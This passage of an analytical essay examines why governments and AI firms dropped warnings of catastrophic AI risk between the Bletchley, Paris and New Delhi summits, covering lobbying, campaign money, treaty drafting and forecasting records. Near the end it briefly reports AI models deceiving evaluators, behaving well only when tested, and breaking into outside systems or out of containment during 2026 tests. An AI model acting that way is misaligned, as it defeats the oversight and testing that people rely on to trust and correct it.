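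He labelled individual sentences by whether they expressed or questioned excessive faith in technology, and whether they took a concern seriously or brushed it aside. Some labels counted double. He then scored each text by subtracting the points against faith in technology from the points for it and calculating the result per thousand words. A positive score means faith in technology dominates.

Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. The score for Google's Sundar Pichai rose from slightly below zero in a 2020 article calling for regulation to strongly positive in a 2025 piece on the Paris summit. Sam Altman's score rose sharply between two texts from 2024. Only the score for Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI fell after ChatGPT's launch.

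In 13 of the texts, the author acknowledged risks but always justified them, played them down or offered a technical fix. In the remaining text, a manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen acknowledged none.

Pérez-Urbina acknowledges that with only two texts per person, it is hard to tell whether someone changed their mind or was addressing a different audience. He also measured enthusiasm for technology, not doubt about catastrophe. He notes that 18 of the 19 did not sign a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but at least three of those 18 signed the extinction statement two months later. He makes no claim about effects on policy, and thinks that politics and the executives' language influenced each other.

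Altman's essay "The Intelligence Age" was among the most one-sided of the 14 texts. OpenAI cited it in its submission to the White House, promising "the next leap in prosperity". It is not known whether officials took anything from it.

### Campaign money arrived late

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which are election committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they stay independent of candidates. It wants one federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks its filings, the network has raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million. About $50 million came from Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

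By April 2026 the network itself claimed a higher total, saying that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). One affiliate does not have to disclose its donors, which may account for some of the difference.

The network's largest target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored a law on frontier AI safety and was running for Congress. It spent $8.2 million against him. Politicians elsewhere who were considering similar laws would have noticed, so campaign money could change what politicians say even if it doesn't affect who wins.

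But Leading the Future launched in August 2025, after the Paris summit, the renaming of both institutes and the publication of the Action Plan, so it can't have caused any of them. The Campaign Legal Center's argument about that earlier period relies on donations to Trump's inauguration, which came early enough to have had an influence. However, the Republican party had promised to scrap Biden's order before those donations.

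Money went to both sides of the debate over regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that a rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation and that its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that the money was not used on elections. Together the two networks spent $21.3 million on the Bores race. On these figures, the side that wanted more regulation outspent its opponents there. The Campaign Legal Center's total of over $180 million counts Anthropic among the donors, so it overstates the money behind deregulation.

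The spending does not seem to have scared voters into agreeing. Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Campaign finance experts told Sledge this was a sign that the groups knew how unpopular AI had become. Most of the Republicans the groups backed then lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

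### OpenAI and Mistral in Europe

The best-documented case of a company lobbying on a draft comes from the EU. In June 2023 TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials over the AI Act in 2022. OpenAI had argued that GPT-3, then its main model, was not in itself "high-risk", a category that would have brought heavy legal duties. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default.

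In 2022, OpenAI privately lobbied for a lighter EU AI Act, months before its chief executive publicly asked the US Senate for stricter rules. This lobbying does less to explain the softening that came later, because it predated the warnings and so was not new in 2025. The final Act also put special duties on models with systemic risk, a category closer to the Bletchley concerns than the "high-risk" category had been.

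French industry had a closer connection to the summit that dropped the old language. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an early adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023 that builds frontier models and publishes many of them openly. He campaigned against strict rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023, the French, German and Italian governments jointly proposed that developers of such models follow codes of conduct instead of binding requirements. President Macron still complained about the EU's AI Act after negotiators had agreed on it, warning that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced.

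Cédric O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on the commission that advised the French government on AI in 2023 and 2024. So did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent critic of warnings about extinction. Anne Bouverot, who co-chaired the commission, later organised the Paris summit and dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

The strongest circumstantial evidence for the industry theory in this history is that the person in charge of the summit had spent months working with people who had a financial interest in lighter rules, or who thought fears of catastrophe were foolish, or both. The statement also suited Mistral's business. The draft that Transformer obtained promised solutions "focusing on open AI models" and conditions in which innovation could "thrive". It also promised to avoid "market concentration", a goal that was more of a worry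 for American giants than for a French start-up.

No evidence shows who proposed which words, and the leaked draft has no comments or tracked changes from a company. France also had its own reasons to want a national champion, so its government might have written the same text without hearing from Mistral.

### The opposite charge from 2023

One difficulty for the industry theory is that critics had also used industry self-interest to explain the warnings. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's main AI research team, told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction to get regulation that would hurt open-source competitors. LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of attempting "regulatory capture". He was not neutral either, because his employer, Meta, was giving its models away and stood to lose from a licensing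 system.

The accusation of self-interest had some basis. When Altman proposed a federal licence for the most capable models in May 2023, OpenAI had the money and lawyers to get one, and a new competitor might not have. But companies' self-interest can explain both why governments adopted the warnings and why they dropped them only if that interest changed in between.

Industry pressure may have softened the language. In its submission, OpenAI described the American lead over China as "not wide" and "narrowing", citing a strong model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. It also counted 781 AI bills in US state legislatures that year. A licence might keep out an American start-up, but it would not stop DeepSeek, and by 2025 fifty sets of state rules were a bigger threat to OpenAI than a lack of federal rules. This makes the capture theory consistent. However, governments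 could see DeepSeek's progress for themselves and might have changed their language because of it, without any lobbying.

Safety advocates lobbied as well. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was helping to pay for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics saw this as a way of steering Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes. This is the same kind of evidence as Kratsios's time at Scale AI, so if one shows improper influence, the other probably does too.

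The safety groups had less success in 2025. In a talk, *The White House AI Action Plan*, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute set out his proposals for the plan, which included a moratorium on AI systems that copy or improve themselves and a shutdown mechanism for every model. The administration adopted neither, and took up far more of OpenAI's proposals than of his.

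## The case that audiences and coalitions decided the wording

Governments also had their own reasons to change the wording. A summit host writes a declaration for a particular audience and needs other governments to sign it. The audience and the signatories can change between summits even if nobody's view of the danger does. A finance minister who fears a banking crisis is unlikely to mention it while trying to attract foreign investors, and a joint statement by ninety finance ministers would probably leave it out whatever each of them believed.

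If audiences and coalitions decided the wording, the same people should have kept talking about catastrophe in other settings, and several did. RUSI's commentary on the Paris summit quotes Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". A year later the British government endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the word "risk". The US government signed it too, seven months after its Action Plan warned plainly about AI-assisted weapons.

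People at the New Delhi summit also talked about these dangers, but the declaration included none of this discussion. Sam Altman told the summit that early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and warned of a global totalitarian regime (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that attendees discussed risks including loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

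### How governments negotiate a declaration

Diplomats learn to negotiate texts mostly at the United Nations. Two diplomats, Last and Lee (2026), describe the process in *Peacocks & Procedure*, a guide for delegates to the UN Human Rights Council. One government, the "penholder", leads the drafting, often with a small group of allies. Its first version is called the "zero draft". Delegates send this to their capitals and wait for instructions, then meet to go through it a few paragraphs at a time and propose changes. The penholder writes a new version, and the process starts again. Private talks between pairs of governments continue after the last open meeting.

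When delegates cannot agree on a phrase, they put it in square brackets and return to it later. The Indian Law Resource Center, which took part in long negotiations on indigenous rights, describes reports full of bracketed text held over for future sessions. Delegates sometimes bracket a phrase for reasons other than objecting to it. *Buckets of Brackets*, a participant's account of a UN meeting from the Ursuline Sisters of Mount Saint Joseph, lists seven kinds of brackets that a facilitator taught newcomers, including "tactical", "waiting" and "weary".

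Small differences in wording can delay agreement on a text. In negotiations over Gaza, some members of the Security Council wanted a "ceasefire" and others a "cessation of hostilities", according to UN Geneva (2024). In a more routine example from Last and Lee, a delegation that dislikes a report asks to change "welcomes" to "notes" and settles for "notes with appreciation".

Negotiators save time by reusing agreed language, because a government that has accepted a phrase will find it awkward to object to it later. The drafters of a convention on the right to development told the UN Human Rights Council that they had made "every possible attempt" to base their text on existing instruments.

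An invented clause shows how these habits can wear down a warning:

| Stage | The clause |
|---|---|
| Zero draft | "We are deeply concerned that AI could cause catastrophic harm." |
| After the first reading | "We [are deeply concerned] [note] that AI could cause [catastrophic] [serious] harm." |
| Compromise | "We recall the Bletchley Declaration and note that AI could cause serious harm." |
| After one more objection | "We recall the Bletchley Declaration." |

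Nobody in this example has to change their mind about AI. One delegation might want a milder verb, another might lack instructions, and a third might be refusing to accept the word "catastrophic" until it gets a paragraph on development aid.

At the Human Rights Council, a member that still dislikes a text can call a vote, propose an amendment, or let the text pass and then make a statement distancing itself from particular paragraphs. An AI summit ends with a list of endorsers instead of a vote, so an unhappy government usually must either sign or stay out. In New Delhi, the EU reportedly signed the declaration without backing everything attached to it.

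The Paris statement went through a version of this process. On 2 December 2024, EU governments authorised the European Commission to negotiate, according to the Council of the European Union, and in January they sent written comments on the drafts. Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that every delegation approved the text on the evening of 6 February. By the next day, the copy sent to EU delegations had a footnote limiting the statement to "civil applications and use of AI only". The 30 January draft that Transformer published has no such footnote. Negotiators often use a footnote to deal with a late objection because it leaves the main text unchanged.

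### What France and India wanted from their summits

President Macron wanted his summit to convey optimism and bring investment to France. The British had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100 people representing 30 countries, while France invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS thought the larger summit made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract interest in its AI industry.

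Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, mostly from private sources. He also promoted France's nuclear power stations, which could supply data centres with electricity. President Trump had promised to "drill, baby, drill" for oil, and Macron told the audience that in France "we just 'plug baby, plug!'" The programme included a Business Day, and France later told other EU governments that Europe's leading AI companies had "benefited greatly" from it (Council of the European Union).

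A warning that AI might kill millions would have been out of place at such an event, and the companies adapted to it too. Many had written the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, but CSIS reports that none presented its framework at the official event. They used the stage to show off new products. According to RUSI, participants hastily organised their own presentations on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around Paris.

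Even so, Macron did not simply tell investors what they wanted to hear. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes him defending regulation: "We need these rules for AI to move forward." Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, and the summit's envoy, Anne Bouverot, had used the same phrase to dismiss catastrophic risks. Organisers who took the danger seriously but wanted a cheerful meeting for investors could have left the subject alone, so the French seem to have disbelieved the warnings as well as finding them inconvenient.

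India was concerned about unequal access to AI. Before the New Delhi summit, S. Krishnan, the senior official at its IT ministry, said many countries feared that AI would become concentrated in a few places and controlled by a few companies, according to Northeast Herald's *Big Tech, Bigger Diplomacy*. He wanted countries everywhere to have access to computing power and models. A government with this aim would worry most that its hospitals and farmers would never get to use AI, and it might see a summit on restraining the most advanced models as an attempt by rich countries to keep AI for themselves.

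DGA Group counted more than 300,000 registrations for the New Delhi summit, and Brookings reported that Krishnan described opening it up as a deliberate choice. The government put up posters across the city saying that for India, AI stood for "ALL INCLUSIVE". India also wanted investment. Its IT minister expected over $200 billion for AI and related technology within two years, Nolan reported, although Indian conglomerates had pledged much of it.

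The Indian case fits the audience explanation better than the French case does. When he co-hosted the Paris summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "governance and standards" to manage AI's risks, according to The Wire. A year later, his government left the word "risk" out of its own declaration, and there is no sign that he had come to think AI was safe.

### DeepSeek and the talk of a race

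The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. R1 came close to the best American models of the time, and anyone could download it. Until then, American politicians could assume that their companies were far enough ahead to be somewhat cautious without losing the lead, but after R1 that looked less likely. R1 may also have encouraged France and India, since it made it seem more plausible that a country without the largest American companies could still compete.

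In Paris, US vice-president JD Vance criticised cooperation with China and promised that America would not waste its opportunity. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* attributed the "dramatic acceleration and shift away from AI safety" to the race between the US and China for dominance.

DeepSeek's release cannot explain the summit's agenda, though, because France had chosen the five topics by November 2024. The release came early enough that it could have affected later drafts of the statement, and the promise of "clear monitoring" of companies' voluntary commitments had disappeared by 30 January, but no published evidence links that change to DeepSeek. The release probably changed the speeches more than the statement. Competition also didn't stop everyone from discussing risk. Chinese experts in Paris were calling for cooperation on AI risk, according to RUSI, and their government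 signed the statement.

### Why Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris

Neither government publicly listed the sentences it objected to, so it helps to separate what officials said from what others reported or guessed.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What officials said | The text was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security | "Excessive regulation" could kill the industry; Vance made this case in general terms |
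| What others reported | Britain would not sign after the US raised concerns about the wording | The US objected to mentions of existential risk, the environment, the UN, inclusivity and diversity |
| What others guessed | Britain wanted to please Trump and American investors | Drafters had used terms that the administration disliked on principle |

Britain gave a mild explanation for refusing to sign the Paris declaration. A spokesperson said the government "agreed with much of the leaders' declaration" and pointed out that it had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris the same day, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. When asked whether Britain was following America, the prime minister's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position". A government source denied that Britain was trying to curry favour.

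Others doubted this. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentions earlier reports that Britain would not sign after the Americans complained about the wording. Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data told Computer Weekly that she could not tell whether Britain objected to anything in particular or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that Britain should strongly consider declining if America did. This does not prove that Britain followed America, but informed people expected the two decisions to be linked.

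The reports about the United States are more relevant here because one of them directly concerns catastrophic risk. According to RUSI, the Times reported on the summit's first day that the US had demanded a statement with no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The European Policy Centre lists the same three objections, possibly from the same report. CSIS mentions a US dislike of multilateralism and of references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

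An American veto may have kept existential risk out of the Paris statement, as the Times reported, but the draft of 30 January didn't mention it either. France kept the environment and the UN in the final text despite reported American demands to remove them, and it lost the American signature. It met the demand on existential risk by leaving out something it had shown little wish to include. French officials may have guessed Trump's views after his election in November, but they were clearly prepared to defy him over subjects they cared about.

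### Why both governments endorsed New Delhi

The US had not softened its position by February 2026. Michael Kratsios, head of the US delegation, said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The US and India also signed a declaration promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

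The text had changed between Paris and New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, does not contain the words "inclusive", "diversity", "environment" or "risk", and it does not mention the UN. It has a passage on energy efficiency in place of the Paris passage on AI and the environment. Its signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", a phrase that MeriTalk, a news site covering US government technology, thought close to the Trump administration's positions. DGA Group believes some provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure".

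*AI Summitry*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that the declaration's breadth "is by design", because it creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. The near-final draft of 10 February, which the Council of the European Union circulated, illustrates this. It has only "A", "B" and "C" where the endorsing countries should be, so India had settled the text before it knew which governments would sign it.

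Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration is harder to explain. It had refused the Paris statement for being vague about global governance and weak on national security, yet the New Delhi declaration covers governance even less and has half a paragraph on security. Perhaps British officials minded vagueness less in a text that did not try to address governance. But the change is also consistent with Britain preferring not to sign without America in 2025 and not facing that choice in 2026.

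### A simple model of vetoes

A simple calculation illustrates the coalition argument. Suppose each signatory can veto a clause and does so independently with the same small probability *p*. With *n* signatories, the clause survives with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses 29 signatories for Bletchley, the usual figure of 61 for Paris, and 88 for the New Delhi declaration at its adoption, as reported in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

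| Each signatory's chance of blocking | Bletchley (29) | Paris (61) | New Delhi (88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 54% | 41% |
| 2% | 56% | 29% | 17% |
| 5% | 23% | 4% | 1% |

If each government has a 2% chance of blocking a warning about catastrophe, the warning has slightly better than even odds of surviving at Bletchley and about a one-in-six chance in New Delhi, even though no government is more hostile to it. A host who wants ninety signatures can therefore expect to lose most contentious clauses.

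The model helps explain why large groups produce bland texts, but it fits these summits poorly. First, governments do not decide independently. All 27 EU members and the EU itself endorsed the New Delhi text, and they discuss such texts together in Brussels. Counting them as one potential blocker reduces the total from 88 to 61 and raises the clause's chance of survival from 17% to 29%. If every government followed the same lead, the chance would be 98% regardless of the number of signatories.

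Some governments are also much more likely than others to block a clause. If the United States has an even chance of blocking one, it reduces the clause's chance of surviving about as much as 34 governments with a 2% chance each. Adding Bhutan and Fiji would matter very little by comparison. A change of president in Washington could therefore change a declaration more than doubling the number of Bletchley signatories would.

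States can also refuse to sign, which leaves the clause in place. Britain and America did this in Paris, and France kept its language on inclusion and the environment. A veto works only if the host wants that government's signature more than it wants the clause. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the New Delhi declaration after India had published it (Free Press Journal, *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration*, 2026), so they could not have blocked any of its wording.

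The earlier summits also fit the model poorly. At Bletchley, Britain got both China and the United States to sign a declaration with a sentence about catastrophic harm. In Seoul, the leaders' declaration had 11 signatories and the ministers' statement had 28. If each signatory had a 2% chance of blocking a contentious clause, the clause would have had an 80% chance of surviving among the leaders and a 57% chance among the ministers. Yet the ministers' statement described severe risks in detail, while the leaders' declaration did not mention them. The hosts' aims for each text evidently mattered more than the number of signatories.

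### Hosts choose their guests

Critics can reply that although the audience explains the wording, choosing that audience was part of the same decision and also needs explaining. France invited investors and a hundred countries, then produced a statement that suited them. A government that thought catastrophe was the pressing issue could have held another small meeting, as Britain did. The AI Now Institute (2026) describes the summits as typically invitation-only and as "sites of hot contestation around who gets heard", and the host has the most say over that.

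Defenders of the coalition view can partly answer this objection by noting that hosts do not choose freely. As host of the first of these summits in a developing country, India could hardly have limited it to the governments and companies building frontier models. A government can also believe in a danger and still use its turn as host for something else, especially if it thinks a different forum would handle the danger better. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, recommended that approach in his RUSI commentary. He warned against steering the Indian summit back towards Bletchley's goals, because mixing extreme risks with development and inclusion would produce watered-down results.

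The coalition explanation fits India better than France. France, China, India and the United States had all agreed to the Bletchley sentence on catastrophic harm, so the easiest way to keep it would have been to copy it into the Paris draft. The explanation would be convincing if France had done that and the Americans had then insisted on removing it. But the sentence is missing from the only full drafts that have leaked, and France had already left weapons and loss of control out of its plan for the summit three months earlier, so the coalition may have had nothing to veto.

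Coalitions therefore explain the signatures better than the drafting. They show why governments that had endorsed the warning at Bletchley later accepted a text without it, and why India avoided words that had put off the Americans in Paris. They do not explain changes that a government or company made alone, such as the renaming of the American institute, which needed no foreign signatures. An audience can be found for almost any wording, including those changes, so finding one is weak evidence that it decided the wording. The audience explanation is most persuasive where one person addressed two audiences at about the same time, as Kyle did in February 2025 when he explained his institute's new name differently to the public and to Parliament.

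## The case that the early warnings lacked credibility and were rightly dropped

Institutions may have dropped their warnings about AI to correct language from 2023 that was wrong or premature. Or officials and campaigners may have chosen milder words so that people would take them seriously, whatever they believed about the danger.

The softer language would show that the warnings deserved to be dropped only if it was a correction rather than a tactic. A critic needs evidence about AI to establish that it was a correction, and evidence about what people were trying to achieve to establish that it was a tactic.

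### Vance's speech in Paris

US vice-president JD Vance made the best-known case for changing the subject on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit. He had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, he told the audience, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. AI could bring a new industrial revolution, but only if innovators are free to take risks.
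2. Restricting AI now would paralyse the technology and protect the companies already ahead.
3. Those companies are often the ones asking for safety rules, so governments should be suspicious of such requests.
4. Governments should therefore concentrate on opportunity.

Vance's conclusion was about priorities, and someone who thought catastrophe quite possible could accept it. He did not claim that AI was safe. He compared it to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, a weapon "dangerous in the wrong hands" but useful in the right ones, and he promised to keep adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities that threaten people. Near the end he said that safety concerns had not all gone "out the window", but that "focus matters".

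Vance's examples were complaints about the EU's rules on online content and data privacy, and about image generators that drew George Washington as black. He did not discuss any rule aimed at biological weapons or loss of control. Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) presented the speech as part of an effort to project President Trump's "forceful new style of diplomacy". The speech is weak evidence that anyone in the administration had examined the warnings of 2023 and found them mistaken, especially as the administration itself warned about AI-assisted weapons in its Action Plan five months later.

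Only the third premise bears on credibility. Asking who gains from a safety rule is reasonable, but a company can profit from a true warning. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction statement, did not run AI companies. By early 2025, large companies were also mostly asking for lighter rules. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, welcomed Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. A politician who applied Vance's test evenly would be just as suspicious of the Chamber's praise.

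### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then his doctoral student, made a more careful case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they did not mean that AI would be unimportant. They meant that it would change society over decades and that people could stay in control of it without drastic measures. Their argument about catastrophe can be put like this:

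1. Catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that people did not intend with disastrous results, is a "speculative" risk, because the true risk may be zero.
2. Nobody can give it a meaningful probability, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from.
3. A liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the strength of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
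4. Defences against superintelligence, such as licences and bans on open models, concentrate power and so worsen other dangers.
5. Governments should therefore build resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm, and should not try to limit who can have powerful AI.

Their example of a speculative risk was the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and more measurements settled the question. They contrasted this with nuclear war, where more observation can't settle whether one will happen because the future is not yet fixed.

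They also argued that the risk might be zero, because organisations hand over important decisions only to systems that have behaved well in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone gave such a system control of a factory or an army.

That argument is weakest against a system that behaves well because it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that researchers had already seen some deception in leading models. They called it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and expected AI to help detect it. People who worry about loss of control doubt that detection will keep up. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed six of the essay's theses, including that governments can set aside "speculative" risks and shouldn't prepare for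 dangers that are not yet immediate. A later rebuttal, *AI is not normal technology*, attributed the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That explanation has the same flaw as Vance's remark about incumbents, because a comforting argument may still be correct.

Even if every premise is right, the conclusion does not justify governments softening their language. Astronomers kept talking about YR4 even though its true risk might be zero, and they pointed more telescopes at it. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise wanted governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal, through research funding, monitoring and reporting of failures. The Bletchley Declaration had similarly described learning about the risks as urgent, and the British government's discussion paper had already described loss of control as hypothetical and disputed. The essay is a better argument against licensing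 AI developers than against the sentence on catastrophic harm.

The essay also came out two months after the Paris statement, so it cannot have influenced it. But its authors report that sceptics of catastrophic risk first came together in 2024, during the fight over a Californian AI safety bill, so similar arguments were circulating well before the summit.

### The complaint that extinction talk crowded out present harms

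Others objected that the warnings distracted from AI's present harms. Their argument depends on three premises: that AI is already doing serious harm, that governments and the public have limited attention, and that talk of extinction takes up a large share of it. If all three are true, governments were right to change the subject even if the danger of extinction was real.

Since the first warnings, critics have argued that AI's present harms deserve more attention. When Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, spoke at the American embassy in London during the Bletchley summit, the New York Times headline read "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here", as listed in The American Presidency Project's *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*. After the Paris summit, a commentary from eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes digital trade in developing countries,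 called the move away from "speculative long-term risks" a leap forward and praised the Paris statement for turning to jobs, consumer protection and market concentration. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise wrote that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than the catastrophic risks. Narayanan shortened this to "Worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence" in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay.

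Researchers have also objected that the warnings gave a false picture of the field. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on making AI safe, drawn from two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research and supplemented with influential papers from elsewhere. The largest group dealt with systems that fail when their data are noisy or unusual. Much of the rest was about monitoring, resisting attacks and learning without accidents. They concluded that safety research grows out of ordinary engineering and that people need not believe in existential risk to take part in it. They note that their method probably understates work on catastrophe, because much of it appears on online forums or comes from companies without peer review. Their search also ended in November 2023.

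Just before the Paris summit, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argued in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations that use a model, so nobody can build it into the model alone. He thought "safe general-purpose AI" was a contradiction in terms.

But Gyevnar, Kasirzadeh and Dobbe wanted governments to worry about more things, and neither work recommends saying less about danger. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh still call extreme risks "an important consideration", and Dobbe complained that the new mood in Washington had made powerful companies less willing to accept regulation.

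The critics may have been right about present harms, but most of the governments that softened their warnings of catastrophe were not acting on that criticism. If they had dropped those warnings to make room for present harms, those harms should have received more attention. They received a little more in Paris, but American officials also softened their language on bias and misinformation, and the British institute gave up work on bias.

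### Which predictions had failed

It is hard to find a prediction from the 2023 warnings that had failed by the Paris summit in February 2025. The extinction statement and the Bletchley Declaration gave no dates or probabilities, and the British government's scientific advisers had only declined to rule out an existential threat.

People prominent in AI had made bolder predictions elsewhere, usually about how quickly it would become useful. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years. Narayanan shows in his slides that the profession is projected to grow for decades. Hinton may have misjudged the job more than the technology, since Narayanan adds that the projected growth doesn't seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at any particular thing.

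AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is an unsigned website that tracks eleven predictions about AI that it selected as the loudest. By September 2026 it had settled five and judged only one correct. Hinton's prediction was among the four failures. The other three were that during 2025 AI would write 90% of code, become smarter than any human and join the workforce as agents. The deadlines for those three had not passed when governments met in Paris. Eleven hand-picked predictions are also a poor sample, and none of the settled ones was about catastrophe.

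The larger scoring exercises, however, suggest that most forecasters underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and mostly only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, by a small margin. Todd advised reading a chief executive's "six months" as six to 18 months.

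The table sets some of his results beside one from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard maths problems (FrontierMath) | 32% solved by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench Pro) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
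| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026, though formal validation could take years |
| Hacking exercises (Cybench) | 62% by the end of 2025 (median in Epoch AI's survey) | 82% |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Not large yet (most forecasters) | Not large yet |

Not every group of forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey predicted AI's 2025 performance on FrontierMath almost exactly and came fairly close on two other tests. Their one large error was on hacking, the subject among these most closely related to catastrophic risk.

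Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and much of the article assesses his own forecasts. Still, he faults himself for underestimating the pace of AI progress. For example, he had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open maths problem by the end of 2027.

These forecasts are about capabilities and money, so they can't show that the warnings were right. A model can solve hard maths problems without being a threat to anyone. But if governments dropped the warnings because they thought AI had been overhyped, they were mistaken about the trend. They also had recent reason for caution, since a review of earlier forecasts in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence found that most experts had been surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023.

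The last row of the table supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected the economy to change slowly. It is less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal can start using AI to break into a hospital's computers immediately, even though the hospital may need years to reorganise itself around AI.

### What was known about misuse and loss of control

The evidence in February 2025 was incomplete but growing. The International AI Safety Report, to which 96 experts contributed, was published just before the summit and covered biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. By Dobbe's account, it found broad disagreement about how the risks would develop. It also found that existing methods could not reliably prevent even "overtly unsafe outputs". Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, also reported a rise in the capabilities most relevant to national security.

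Uncertainty doesn't explain why governments warned in 2023 and stopped in 2025. An official could honestly have said in either year that nobody had shown AI to be capable of causing a catastrophe, and there was even less evidence to go on in 2023.

The evidence later became stronger, most clearly on hacking. In 2026, several companies' models broke into real outside systems during tests. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer suing AI companies over copyright, thinks media predictions of catastrophe are too close to science fiction. Yet in *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) called the idea of AI systems hacking their way out of containment "plausible" and said it was already happening.

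### Why a quiet year or two proves little

No AI catastrophe happened between the Bletchley and Paris summits. How much should that have reassured anyone? A hypothetical minister is evenly divided between the view that AI poses no catastrophic risk and the view that it carries a fixed chance of catastrophe each year. Two years then pass without a catastrophe.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe, if the warning is right | Chance of two quiet years anyway | Minister's confidence in the warning afterwards |
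|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 49% |
| 10% | 81% | 45% |
| 50% | 25% | 20% |

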